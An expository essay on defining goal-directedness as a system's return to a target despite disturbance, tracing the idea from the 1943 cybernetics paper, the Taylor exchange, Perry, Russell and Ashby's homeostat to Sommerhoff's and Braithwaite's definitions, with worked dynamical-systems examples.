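# Goal-Directedness as Return to a Target Despite Disturbance: From Cybernetics to Optimizing Systems

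## What does it mean for a system to return to a target?

People treat a thing as goal-directed when they explain what it does by the end it tends toward, as when they say that a heron stands still to catch a fish or a missile turns to hit an aircraft. Philosophers disagree about what makes such an explanation true. Some reserve goals for things with minds. Others think a thing's goals depend on what natural selection or a designer produced it to do. On the system-property view, a system has a goal because of its present organization and behavior, regardless of its history or whether it has a mind. Proponents usually say that such a system reaches or keeps some target from many starting points and despite disturbances.

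The idea took its modern shape in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, when *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tied purpose to correcting errors. Philosophers of biology then built stricter definitions on it, and *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gave a version for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. All these definitions use the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how things change over time under a fixed rule.

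### States and trajectories

A state is a description of a system's condition at one moment, complete enough to determine what happens next. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), one of the field's founding textbooks, uses a pendulum to show why this requirement can be hard to meet. An experimenter pulls the pendulum 30° to one side, releases it, and records its angle every quarter of a second: 30°, 10°, −24°. Here 10° is followed by −24°, but when the experimenter holds the pendulum still at 10° and then releases it, the next angle is 3°. The pendulum's state must therefore include its angular velocity as well as its angle.

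Ashby concluded that a system, for scientific purposes, is a list of variables rather than a physical object. A real pendulum has an angle and an angular velocity, but it also has a temperature, a surface film of moisture and some bacterial contamination, so someone has to decide which variables to leave out. The state space is the set of all conditions that the chosen variables allow. If the variables are the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the state space is a plane with one variable along each axis. A trajectory is the path that a system takes through its state space.

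### A worked example

Let $x$ be a single number, say a temperature in degrees, that changes step by step according to the rule

$$x_{\text{next}} = 20 + a\,(x - 20).$$

The bracket holds the gap between the present value and 20. Each step multiplies that gap by $a$, so after $n$ steps the gap is $a^n$ times its initial value. With $a = 0.5$, a system that starts at 28 moves to 24, 22 and then 21. Now suppose something from outside adds 6 in the middle of the run. This is a disturbance, meaning a change imposed on a system or its surroundings that would move the system away from the target if nothing compensated. The table shows three versions of the rule under the same disturbance.

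| | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Step 1 | 24 | 28 | 28.8 |
| Step 2 | 22 | 28 | 29.68 |
| Step 3 | 21 | 28 | 30.65 |
| Push of +6 | 27 | 34 | 36.65 |
| Step 4 | 23.5 | 34 | 38.31 |
| Step 5 | 21.75 | 34 | 40.14 |
| Step 6 | 20.88 | 34 | 42.16 |

After a push, the value returns to the target if $a = 0.5$ and stays where the push left it if $a = 1$. If $a = 1.1$, it keeps moving away from the target, and the push speeds it up. A late bus behaves like this last case, because more passengers collect at the stops ahead of it and picking them up delays it further.

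Ashby's own trio was a cube resting on a face, a billiard ball on a table and a cone balanced on its point. Tilt the cube by 5° and it falls back. Roll the ball and it stays where it stops. Tilt the cone and it topples. All three stand still until something disturbs them, just as all three versions of the rule stand still at exactly 20, so watching an undisturbed system cannot tell them apart. Ashby's formal test follows directly. Write $T$ for the rule, $e$ for a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and $D$ for a displacement. Then $e$ is stable under $D$ if

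$$\lim_{n \to \infty} T^n(D(e)) = e,$$

that is, if pushing the system off $e$ and then applying the rule over and over brings it back to $e$.

The rule uses only the current value, so once a push has moved the value to 27, the system continues exactly as it would have if it had started at 27. So for a single displacement, "from many starting points" and "despite disturbances" are the same test, provided that the state includes everything relevant.

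A lasting disturbance is another matter. Keep $a = 0.5$ but add 1 at every step:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 20 + 0.5\,(x - 20) + 1.$$

From 20, the value rises to 21, 21.5, 21.75, and eventually settles at 22. There the rule removes half of the gap of 2, which is 1, and the push adds 1 back. In general, a constant push $c$ leaves a lasting gap of $c/(1-a)$, as long as $a$ lies between −1 and 1. With $a = 0.9$, the system still recovers from a single push of any size, but a steady push of 1 makes it settle at 30. Similarly, a cyclist who recovers from every gust may still ride a metre off line in a steady crosswind. A definition that requires return "despite disturbances" therefore needs to specify whether the disturbances are single or steady pushes, because a system can recover from the first kind but not the second.

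### Attractors and basins

When $a = 0.5$ and nothing pushes the system, 20 is an attractor, which is a state or set of states that a system approaches from all nearby states and then stays in. A freely swinging pendulum also has an attractor, at the bottom of its arc. An attractor can also be a closed loop in state space rather than a single point. Heylighen (1998), in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*, gives the example of the pendulum of a spring-driven clock, which settles into one regular swing from different starting positions.

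The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up in a given attractor. Heylighen compares this to rainfall, where the place a drop lands determines which river it joins and so which lake it reaches. In the example with $a = 0.5$, the basin of 20 is the whole number line, which is unusually large. In his lecture notes, the mathematician John Milnor uses the rule $x_{\text{next}} = x^2(3 - 2x)$, which has two basins (Milnor (2001), *Attraction and Repulsion*). Between 0 and 1, every start below one half goes to 0 and every start above it goes to 1. After a push from 0.3 to 0.4, the system still goes to 0, but after a push from 0.4 to 0.6 it "returns" just as reliably to 1.

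Milnor's exact definition of an attracting set has three conditions. The rule must map the set onto itself, every trajectory that starts close enough to the set must end up there, and trajectories that start close enough must also stay close, a condition known as Liapunov stability. The third condition does not follow from the other two. Milnor gives a rule on a circle that satisfies them but breaks the third, because a point that starts just past the target on one side travels all the way round before it arrives. This counts as return if the system only has to reach the target eventually, but not if it also has to stay near the target.

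The same notes contain a general result about lasting disturbances. If a system has a bounded attracting set and the change to its rule is small enough, the changed system still has an attracting set close to the old one. How close depends on the size of the change. The move from 20 to 22 is an example.

### Feedback, closed loops and policies

So far nothing has been said about what makes the value go back. One common mechanism is negative feedback: control in which the measured gap between the present state and the target drives action that shrinks the gap. Someone adjusting a shower tap does this by hand. The example rule fits the pattern once we rewrite it with $k = 1 - a$:

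$$x_{\text{next}} = x - k\,(x - 20).$$

Here $k$, which engineers call the gain, is the fraction of the gap that each correction removes. Increasing $k$ helps only up to a point. With $k = 1.5$, the value overshoots but settles: 28, 16, 22, 19. With $k = 2.1$, the swings grow: 28, 11.2, 29.68, 9.35.

Gain also determines the lasting gap, which is $c/k$. Raising the gain shrinks the gap but risks instability, and the same trade-off appears in more complex systems. In a simulated process from Åström and Murray's *Feedback Systems* (2020), gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave the output short of a new setting by 50, 33 and 17 percent, and a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable. The standard solution is integral action, which adds a correction proportional to the running total of past gaps. The system can't settle while a gap remains, because the total and the correction would keep growing. In the earlier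 example, subtracting a tenth of the running total at each step brings the value back to 20 despite the constant push. The total is then 10, and a tenth of it exactly cancels the push.

Negative feedback is only one way to make a system return to a target. Ashby describes a pair of variables in which each becomes half of the other's previous value. Raising either one raises the other, so the feedback is positive, but both still shrink to zero from any starting values. The equation also doesn't specify a mechanism. A cup of tea that loses half its excess warmth every ten minutes in a 20-degree room follows the rule with $a = 0.5$, though nothing in the cup measures the gap between its temperature and the room's. Di Paolo (2006) remarks that one can see any stable system either as blindly obeying its nature or as very skilled at getting back to equilibrium. A marble settling in a bowl became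 the standard example of this worry.

In a closed loop, a system's outputs change its surroundings, and the changed surroundings become its next inputs. A lawn sprinkler on a timer runs even in the rain, but adding a soil-moisture sensor closes the loop, because the water it puts out changes the reading that determines whether it runs again. A policy is the rule inside such a loop that maps what an agent (whatever does the acting) observes to what it does, such as "brake at red, go at green." In current AI, the policy is usually a trained neural network.

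### The general form

The definitions in this family share one form:

*A system is directed at G if it reaches G, or keeps to G, from many starting states and despite disturbances of some class.*

Ashby's formula is a strict case of this form, with a single state as G, one stated displacement and unlimited time. He explicitly treated goal-seeking as a kind of stability. Flint's optimizing system is a broader case, a physical process that moves toward a small set of configurations from anywhere in a large basin, despite perturbations. *Goal-directedness* (Heylighen and Joslyn 2001, Principia Cybernetica Web) defines goals in nearly the same way, as conditions that a system tries to achieve and maintain against obstacles. G need not be good for anyone. Ashby's example is burning petrol, which returns to the fully lit state after something half puts it out.

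As it stands the form is a template, and a definition has to settle five things before anyone can apply it.

1. The boundary of the system. The constant push of 1 counted as a disturbance because its source lay outside. Draw the boundary around the source as well and the rule becomes $x_{\text{next}} = 22 + 0.5\,(x - 22)$. The numbers are identical, but now the system returns perfectly to 22 and nothing is disturbing it.
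2. The state space. The angle of a clock's pendulum never comes to rest, while the width of its swing does. Whether the clock returns to a single value depends on which variable goes on the list. A missile that chases an aircraft has no fixed place to reach, but the distance between the two has a fixed target of zero.
3. The target set. Heylighen and Joslyn allow a range, such as a body temperature between about 35 and 40 °C. Under the constant push, the example stays on target if the target is 18 to 22 and misses if it is 19 to 21.
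4. The class of disturbances. A pencil standing on its flat end survives a tilt of 1° and may not survive 5°. When engineers call a radio circuit stable, Ashby notes, they mean against ordinary voltage fluctuations and not against lightning.
5. The time allowed. With $a = 0.5$ the value never lands exactly on 20, since the gap only halves. It comes within half a degree after 4 steps. With $a = 0.99$ that takes 276 steps, and an observer who stops at 50 will report that the system has failed.

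These choices interact, as the example of the constant push shows. Two people who make them differently can disagree about whether a system returns to its target, even when both have recorded all of its movements.

### Why anyone wanted such a definition

Defining purpose as return to a target was attractive because it made purpose scientifically respectable. Explanations by purpose seem to run backwards in time, as when we say that a heron is standing still now because of a fish it has not yet caught. Heylighen and Joslyn write that to a scientist trained in Newtonian thinking, causes lie in the past, and a future state that acts on the present is close to mysticism. The alternative was vitalism, the belief that a special life force animates living things. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that teleology, or explanation by purpose, had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people had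 defined it as a cause that comes after its effect.

The recurrence resolves the puzzle, at least for simple cases. The value falls from 28 to 24 because it is currently 28 and the rule already contains the number 20. The calculation uses no future value. We can still truly say that the system is heading for 20, and that it would head there from 35 or −3, and this is a claim about the rule and its possible trajectories. The claim requires no mind or life force, so it applies in the same sense to an animal and a machine.

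Returning to an attractor may also be too little to count as having a goal. Milnor reports that a group of evolutionary biologists objected strongly even to the word "attractor", because to them it implied a purposive mechanism steering evolution. He answered that in dynamics the word only describes where typical trajectories go, and that nothing in the attractor pulls them there. If he is right, then either goals were never more than attractors in this sense, or a definition of goals in terms of attractors leaves something out.

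### Two test cases

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches a heater on and off to keep it near a setting. The usual disturbances are drafts, open windows and cold nights. Someone could also hold a match under the sensor, which would keep the heater off while the room cools, or turn the dial, which would move the target. We have to choose whether the class of disturbances includes these changes. We also have to choose whether the system's boundary includes the room, without which there is no temperature for the thermostat to restore.

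The other case is a trained policy. Suppose engineers train a neural network to drive a small robot to its charging dock, adjusting the network whenever the robot does badly. The finished policy is a fixed mapping from camera images to wheel commands, and it has a trajectory only when it runs in a closed loop with a robot and a room. If someone moves the robot to a far corner, it may well drive back to the dock. But if the dock stood against a blue wall in every training room, the runs so far fit "reaches the dock" and "reaches the blue wall" equally well. An observer can determine which target set describes the robot's behavior only by using a disturbance that separates the two, such as moving the dock away from the wall.

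## What did the cyberneticians claim in 1943?

The 1943 paper came out of a wartime gunnery problem. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing a gap, in this case between the plane and the exploding shells. The Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth influenced the idea that the same analysis should cover animals and people.

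*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of control devices, traces feedback to the third century BC, when Ktesibios of Alexandria built a water clock that kept its supply vessel at a constant level, much as a flush toilet refills its tank. The 1943 paper's new claim was that purpose in general works through feedback. The paper argues for this in seven pages, most of which classify behavior.

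### Sorting behavior from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues called their method behavioristic. They separated an object from its surroundings and studied only its inputs and outputs. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. They left the object's internal structure to a different method, functional analysis. A study of inputs and outputs can therefore treat a cat and a torpedo alike, even though one is made largely of protein and the other of metal.

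The cyberneticians defined "behavior" as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that an outside observer can detect. Since that covers almost everything, they narrowed it with four questions. Each question after the first applies only to behavior that got a "yes" in the row above.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its output? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
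| Can one interpret the behavior as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Random: a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behavior on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a machine that steers by the light of its target | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive: a cat heading for where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

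A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it steers with energy that stays outside it in the moving air. An active object may have taken in its energy earlier, as long as the present input doesn't directly power the output.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a torpedo, that condition is contact with a ship. The definition suits pursuit better than regulation, because a room that stays at 20 degrees has no special relation in time or space to another object. The paper does not mention the thermostat, which is now the standard example of cybernetic purpose.

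"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed specifically to have no purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement leads to no specific final condition. A person can use a gun to hit a target but can also fire it at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to how the gun performs. On this account, a machine is not purposeful merely because its designer or user has a purpose. The paper does classify a target-seeking torpedo as intrinsically purposeful, and notes that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines like it.

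Rosenblueth and colleagues divided prediction into orders. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Using a sling or a bow requires still higher orders. A bloodhound following a trail makes no prediction, because smell gives it only distance, and prediction requires a time axis and at least one spatial axis. Without offering experimental evidence, Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that the nervous systems of rats and dogs can't make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this might be part of what separates people from other mammals.

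Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledged that their scheme was arbitrary. Each division picks out one feature that interested them and leaves an "amorphous remainder". They also listed other divisions, such as linear versus non-linear, that would serve other uses.

### When correction makes things worse

Continuous feedback can make a machine miss its target. For example, a machine might chase a moving lamp, steering by the direction and intensity of the light. When the lamp moves, the machine turns to follow but swings too far. It then gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots by more, and eventually misses the lamp altogether. The example rule behaved the same way when its gain was too high.

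Rosenblueth and colleagues explained that poorly damped feedback can turn from negative to positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. If each correction takes effect half a swing late, for example, a leftward push meant to correct a swing to the right arrives when the machine is already too far left, and drives it further left.

They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious motor disturbance at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Based on the analogy between this clinical test and a failing machine, they suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

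The patient also shows that feedback can guide behavior that never reaches its target. The gap between the glass and his mouth guides his hand throughout, and although he never closes it, we would still say he was trying to drink. The cooling cup of tea is the reverse case, because it returns to room temperature without measuring anything. The 1943 account of teleological behavior is about how error guides the movement, whereas the general form "reaches G, or keeps to G" is about whether the movement succeeds.

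### Problems in the text

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", because reaching a goal requires some signal from it at some time. A few lines later they described purposeful behavior without feedback, using the example of a snake striking at a frog. The strike is probably over before nerve impulses can travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles.

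The snake saw the frog before it struck, so a signal from the goal did direct the strike, which on a charitable reading satisfies the words "at some time". But the snake got no such signal during the strike, so it couldn't correct an overshoot the way negative feedback does.

Their other example is harder to defend. They imagined a machine set to run into a luminous object, although the machine is insensitive to light and no other signal from the object affects it. Taken alone, the machine looks much like an aimed gun, and they had just denied that a gun is intrinsically purposeful. One could count the person who aimed the machine as part of the system, but then the machine would no longer be the purposeful object.

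The simplest fix is to drop the sentence about all purposeful behavior and keep the narrower definition near the end of the paper, where "teleological" means controlled by negative feedback. The snake's strike is then purposeful but not teleological, which matches the paper's table.

The words "may be interpreted" are a bigger problem, because an observer with enough imagination can interpret almost any movement as directed to a goal. This makes it unclear how a torpedo could be intrinsically purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

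Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defended the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects a purpose and does not command particular muscles to contract in sequence. They called this selection a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. They also thought it explained why experimenters had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the motor cortex, since an electrode triggers the output pathways without triggering a purpose. This may be right about people, but it is a claim about what happens inside them, which the behavioristic method was supposed to ignore. It also doesn't help with the torpedo, which has no voluntary activity.

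Even with negative feedback, an observer has to choose a goal before there is an error to measure, because "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". Negative feedback still looks like a better source of objectivity, because whether a torpedo corrects its course doesn't depend on who is watching.

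An observer can partly establish from inputs and outputs whether a system uses feedback. If a ship is towed sideways after a torpedo has been fired at it and the torpedo turns, the observer can tell, without opening the casing, that the ship's position affects the torpedo's course during the run. If a frog is moved in the middle of a snake's strike, the snake should miss if it strikes without feedback. Both tests are behavioral, but Rosenblueth and colleagues based their argument about the snake on the speed of its nerves, which is a fact about its internal workings.

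Such tests can't show that anything inside the object registers the gap. A hot cup of tea carried into a colder room cools toward the room's temperature, at a rate that depends on the gap at each moment. The energy it gives off comes from its own store, so the 1943 scheme, read literally, even classes the cup as active. To exclude it, one has to look for a part that senses the error and a path from that part to whatever acts on the error. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described the problem in those terms, as one of signals in closed paths, where information went round the circuit and energy was immaterial. His account describes structure and drops the energy test with which the 1943 classification began.

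### The exchange with Richard Taylor

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published the paper, carried a critique of it by Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University. The same issue included a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, followed by a rejoinder from Taylor.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticized the 1943 paper's definitions. If behavior is any change relative to the surroundings, he noted, then a static object "behaves" whenever things move around it. The paper also never defines "correlation". In ordinary use the word means only that two things stand in some mutual relation, and one of Taylor's examples was the hands of a clock. He thought this left the 1943 argument unaffected, but it is a problem for the claim that a clock has no goal. After a clock has run down, its hands still stand in a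 definite relation to each other and to the time of day, and "correlation" alone can't explain why this relation isn't the clock's goal.

Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that there seemed to be little if anything in their 1943 paper that Taylor did not object to. His objections covered their criteria for purpose, their contrast between the vague and the general, and the idea that a system can reach a final condition. More broadly, he worried that one can't identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. We readily say that a torpedo's goal is the ship, for example, partly because we know what navies use torpedoes for. He also raised the problem of people who seek things that don't exist.

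Their reply described a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it, clearly implying that it would make none. The example works well against anyone who thinks an observer must first find out whether a mind is controlling the car. It is a weaker answer to Taylor's broader worry, because their description gives the car a "clear purpose" from the start. An observer who saw only the chase would still have to work out whether the car was trying to hit the man or keep him in sight.

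In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that Rosenblueth and Wiener had cleared up some difficulties and had justly rebuked him for not giving his own account of purpose. He then proposed that purposive behavior requires a desire for something and a belief that the behavior will help bring it about. He used both "desire" and "belief" broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also observed that people don't have to watch their own behavior to know their purposes.

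That last remark is the rejoinder's strongest argument against the behavioristic method. If someone can know a purpose without looking at any behavior, behavior seems to be evidence of purpose rather than purpose itself. A defender of the 1943 view can reply that how people learn of a purpose doesn't settle what a purpose is. A follow-up note, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), criticized the whole discussion for overlooking the psychological side.

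Taylor was right that the 1943 definitions, read literally, count far too many things as purposeful. His own proposal excludes the torpedo, but only by explaining purpose in terms of desire and belief, which themselves need explaining. Later philosophers of biology, especially Ernest Nagel, still tried to define goals without mentioning minds, under stricter conditions.

### Older accounts of the same pattern

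Taylor also pointed out that the thesis was not new. In 1917, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed what Taylor called a virtually identical view, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* distinguished a tendency *to* equilibrium from a tendency *to maintain* equilibrium. A clock tends to equilibrium as it runs down. It would tend to maintain its tension only if it had a mechanism that rewound the spring whenever it ran out. A candle flame does nothing to counteract a gust of wind. It regains its shape only because the gust has passed and the original causes operate as before.

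Perry wrote the condition for maintenance as a sum:

$$O_1 + E_a - O_r = O_1$$

Here $O_1$ is the organism's initial state, $E_a$ is the effect of the environment, and $O_r$ is the response. The response must vary with the disturbance so that the two cancel. The governor meets this condition. In James Watt's version of 1788, two metal balls spin around a shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and reduce the steam; if it slows down, they drop and let more steam in. A furnace with a thermostat also meets the condition, and Perry thought it didn't matter that people had designed the furnace, since such a mechanism might have arisen in nature.

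He also described cases in which the response comes before the disturbance. A bird that flies south in autumn has not yet been cold or hungry, and only the whole flight, not its first hours, offsets the winter. Such cases resemble the predictive class of 1943. They are a problem for any account in which a present error drives the behavior, because the bird's error lies in the future and never occurs if the migration succeeds. A cybernetician could say that the bird corrects a predicted error, but then something in the bird has to represent the prediction.

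Perry declined to call these mechanisms purposive. Each follows a fixed rule, $E + R = C$, in which the response $R$ varies with the environment $E$ and the result $C$ stays constant. Given the rule, the response happens because of the stimulus. We could say it happens because of the result only if the result itself determined whether the response occurs. Perry reserved the word "purpose" for adjustment that can itself be modified. He admitted that this was partly a choice of labels, and that it would not be nonsense to call the thermostat's set temperature good and an open window bad.

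Biologists were collecting the same pattern from animals and plants. *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell 2018) reprints a chapter from 1945 in which E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, gave five rules that hold "normally, though not invariably":

1. Action stops when the goal is reached.
2. If the goal is not reached, action usually persists.
3. The action may vary. If one method fails, others may follow, and where several methods normally work together, more of one can make up for less of another.
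4. The same goal can be reached in different ways and from different beginnings, and the end is more constant than the route.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

The report calls much of this persistence (rules 2 and 3) and plasticity (rule 4). In one of Russell's examples, people repeatedly took eggs from the nest of a northern flicker, a woodpecker that commonly lays five to nine, and it laid 71 in 73 days. In another, a surgeon removes the lens of a newt's eye, and a new one grows from the upper edge of the iris, tissue that plays no part in forming the lens in the embryo. Russell also gives examples in which outside help ends the activity. A beetle on its back stops struggling when someone gives it something to cling to, and a rabbit that has lost blood makes no new red cells if a quick transfusion replaces the lost ones.

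An observer can check the first four rules by watching and intervening, and none of them rules out a machine. The fifth expresses Russell's conviction that organisms strive in a way that no inorganic system does. He knew that a stone rolls downhill to a natural stopping place, and that an inorganic system may reach the same equilibrium from different starts. But he thought organisms were distinctive in actively persisting and using alternative means.

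One of his cases was the behavior of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that Herbert Jennings had described in 1906. Jennings directed a stream of carmine particles at it. At first it carried on as normal, then it bent away, briefly reversed the beating of its cilia to throw the particles off, and finally contracted into its tube. When it came out and met the particles again, it contracted at once without repeating the earlier responses. After many contractions it broke loose and swam away to build a new tube elsewhere. Russell thought this involved something like practical judgment, but W. Ross Ashby used the same observations to argue that no judgment was needed.

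### Ashby's stability account and the homeostat

Ashby, a psychiatrist, had identified adaptive behavior with stable equilibrium in 1940, three years before the paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues. On his account, an animal is adapted when its variables and those of its surroundings interact so that the whole system is stable. His usual example was a kitten in front of a fire, whose behavior is chaotic at first and later becomes effective. Stability can describe the kitten once it has learned, but it doesn't explain how the kitten comes to have a stable arrangement, and Ashby proposed a machine to explain this.

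Ashby built the homeostat from military surplus parts. The first entry about it in his notebooks dates from 19 November 1946, according to the British Library (2016). The homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the central position, and these currents pushed their magnets. The settings on each connection determined the direction and strength of the push.

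With some settings, the magnets moved to the center and returned there when someone displaced them, but with others they moved away from it at increasing speed. Up to this point, the homeostat was an ordinary system that might or might not be stable, like the example rule with different values of $a$.

Ashby then added a stepping switch to each unit, with 25 positions whose values he had taken from a table of random numbers. Four switches gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. While a magnet stayed beyond about 45 degrees from the center, its switch kept stepping to new positions, and it stopped once a combination brought the magnet back. The machine therefore replaced bad combinations and kept a good one without any information about which would work. Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable.

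In one demonstration, Ashby used a single unit and reversed a connection by hand, which made it unstable. The magnet swung away from its central position, the switch moved to a new setting, and that setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test, with three units running, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fiber so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The system became unstable and then reached new settings that restored stability. Those settings depended on the fiber, so the system became unstable again when he removed it.

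Reversing a connection is a different sort of disturbance from pushing a magnet, because it changes the rule by which the magnets move. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary autopilot would make each roll worse until the plane turned over. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but once the deviation grew large enough to trigger new settings, it would level the plane.

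How special the homeostat looks depends on which variables an observer records. An observer who records only the four magnets sees the rule governing them change several times before the machine settles. If the observer also records the four switches, the eight variables together obey one fixed rule throughout, and Ashby agreed that on this description the machine doesn't differ essentially from an ordinary stable system. Perry might have accepted the homeostat as a case of modifiable adjustment on the four-variable description but rejected it as automatic on the eight-variable one.

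The homeostat also fits the 1943 definition of a goal poorly, because its magnets return to a position rather than pursue another object. Ashby set the limits at 45 degrees, and the machine found its own way of staying within them. A later assessment, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, suggests replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor" in his theory and predicts that some of his results will not hold.

Blind trial also gets slower as a system grows. Suppose each unit independently has an even chance of landing on a good setting, and all of them must be right at once. Four units would then need 16 tries on average, and a hundred would need about 10³⁰. The homeostat's units are not independent, so these figures don't apply to it, but the trend is in the same direction. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle put a faithful simulation of the device into a simulated robot and found that adding units increased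 the time it needed.

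## How did philosophers of biology turn this into a definition?

The 1943 account used an observer's interpretation to identify a system's goal, and feedback to explain how the system pursued it. Between 1947 and 1961, three writers looked for a firmer basis in the pattern of causes and effects, asking over what range of circumstances the same end would come about. They were Gerd Sommerhoff, who wrote on theoretical biology; R. B. Braithwaite, a philosopher of science at Cambridge; and Ernest Nagel, who taught philosophy at Columbia University.

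All three wanted a definition that would fit a person, a kidney and a torpedo equally well. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Nagel praised Sommerhoff for this aim.

### Directive correlation

In *Analytical biology*, Sommerhoff (1950) based his account of goal-directedness on a relation he called directive correlation. For example, when a goalkeeper faces a penalty, the kick determines where the ball will cross the line and, because she sees the kick, where her hands go. She makes the save if the two places match. A single save could be a guess, but if she would also have gone right for a kick to the right and stayed put for a kick down the middle, her movement is directively correlated with the ball's path, with respect to the save.

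The definition has four terms, spread over three times:

- $C$, at time $t_0$, is the earlier event, here the kick. Sommerhoff's name for it was the coenetic variable.
- $E$, at the later time $t_1$, is the state of the environment, here the place where the ball arrives.
- $R$, also at $t_1$, is the response, here the place where the hands arrive.
- $G$, at a still later time $t_2$, is the target, here the save. Sommerhoff called it the focal condition.

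$R$ is directively correlated with $E$ with respect to $G$ if there is a range of possible values of $C$ that meets two conditions. Any change of $C$ within the range changes both $E$ and $R$. And each pair of $E$ and $R$ that results leads to $G$, while a mismatched pair would not. For any two values $c$ and $c'$ in the range, then,

$$E(c) \text{ together with } R(c') \text{ leads to } G \text{ if and only if } c = c'.$$

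A bricked-up goal also stops every shot, but the bricks don't move, so there is no response to correlate with the shot. A keeper who always dives left doesn't meet the definition either, even when the ball goes left, because the dive doesn't depend on the shot.

The definition doesn't require the response to be corrected along the way. This resolves the case of the snake that strikes at a frog, which was awkward for the 1943 paper. The frog's position just before the strike affects both where the frog is a moment later and where the snake's head goes. If those two places would have matched for many initial positions of the frog, the strike is directively correlated with the frog's position, even though the snake can't adjust once it has started.

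The 1943 paper's other example is a machine that cannot sense light but that someone aims at a lamp. After launch, moving the lamp does not change the machine's course, so the two are uncorrelated. Before launch, the lamp's position does affect the course through the person taking aim, so the correlation belongs to the person and the machine together.

The definition also covers cases in which there is no gap yet to measure. A snowshoe hare turns white in autumn because the days are getting shorter. The time of year brings both the short days and the snow, so the hare's coat usually matches the ground, though the hare never compares them. In a year when the snow comes late, the date no longer determines the color of the ground, and the hare is white against brown earth. Perry's migrating bird fits the definition in the same way, because the season brings on both the winter and the flight.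 We don't have to describe the flight as correcting an error that hasn't happened yet.

Oddly, $E$ and $R$ play the same part in the formula, so if the hands are directively correlated with the ball, the ball is also directively correlated with the hands. We know that the keeper is trying to make the save and the ball isn't, but this doesn't follow from the definition. Someone has to decide beforehand which is the system and which is its surroundings.

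### Variancy and plasticity

Braithwaite had proposed another test in *Teleological Explanation* (1947) and developed it in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). His account suits a common sort of prediction. For example, if a cat always comes home for supper, her owner can predict that she will be home at six o'clock without knowing which route she will take.

Start a system in some state $e$. Let $f$ stand for all the outside conditions that act on it along the way, which Braithwaite called field conditions. Together, $e$ and $f$ determine a chain of events. Now choose a type of event as the goal, and write $\Gamma$ for it. A chain attains the goal if it ends in an event of type $\Gamma$ and contains no earlier one. The variancy is the set of all field conditions under which the chain attains the goal:

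$$V(e, \Gamma) = \{\, f : \text{the chain from } e \text{ under } f \text{ ends in } \Gamma \,\}.$$

Braithwaite called the system's behavior plastic when this set has more than one member. The larger the set, the more plastic the behavior.

The variancy resembles a basin of attraction, except that we vary the system's surroundings and keep its starting state fixed, whereas for a basin we vary the starting state under a fixed rule. If the later field conditions all follow from how the surroundings were at the start, we can treat the system and its surroundings as one bigger system. Then $e$ and $f$ together are one starting state of the bigger system, and the variancy is a slice through its basin.

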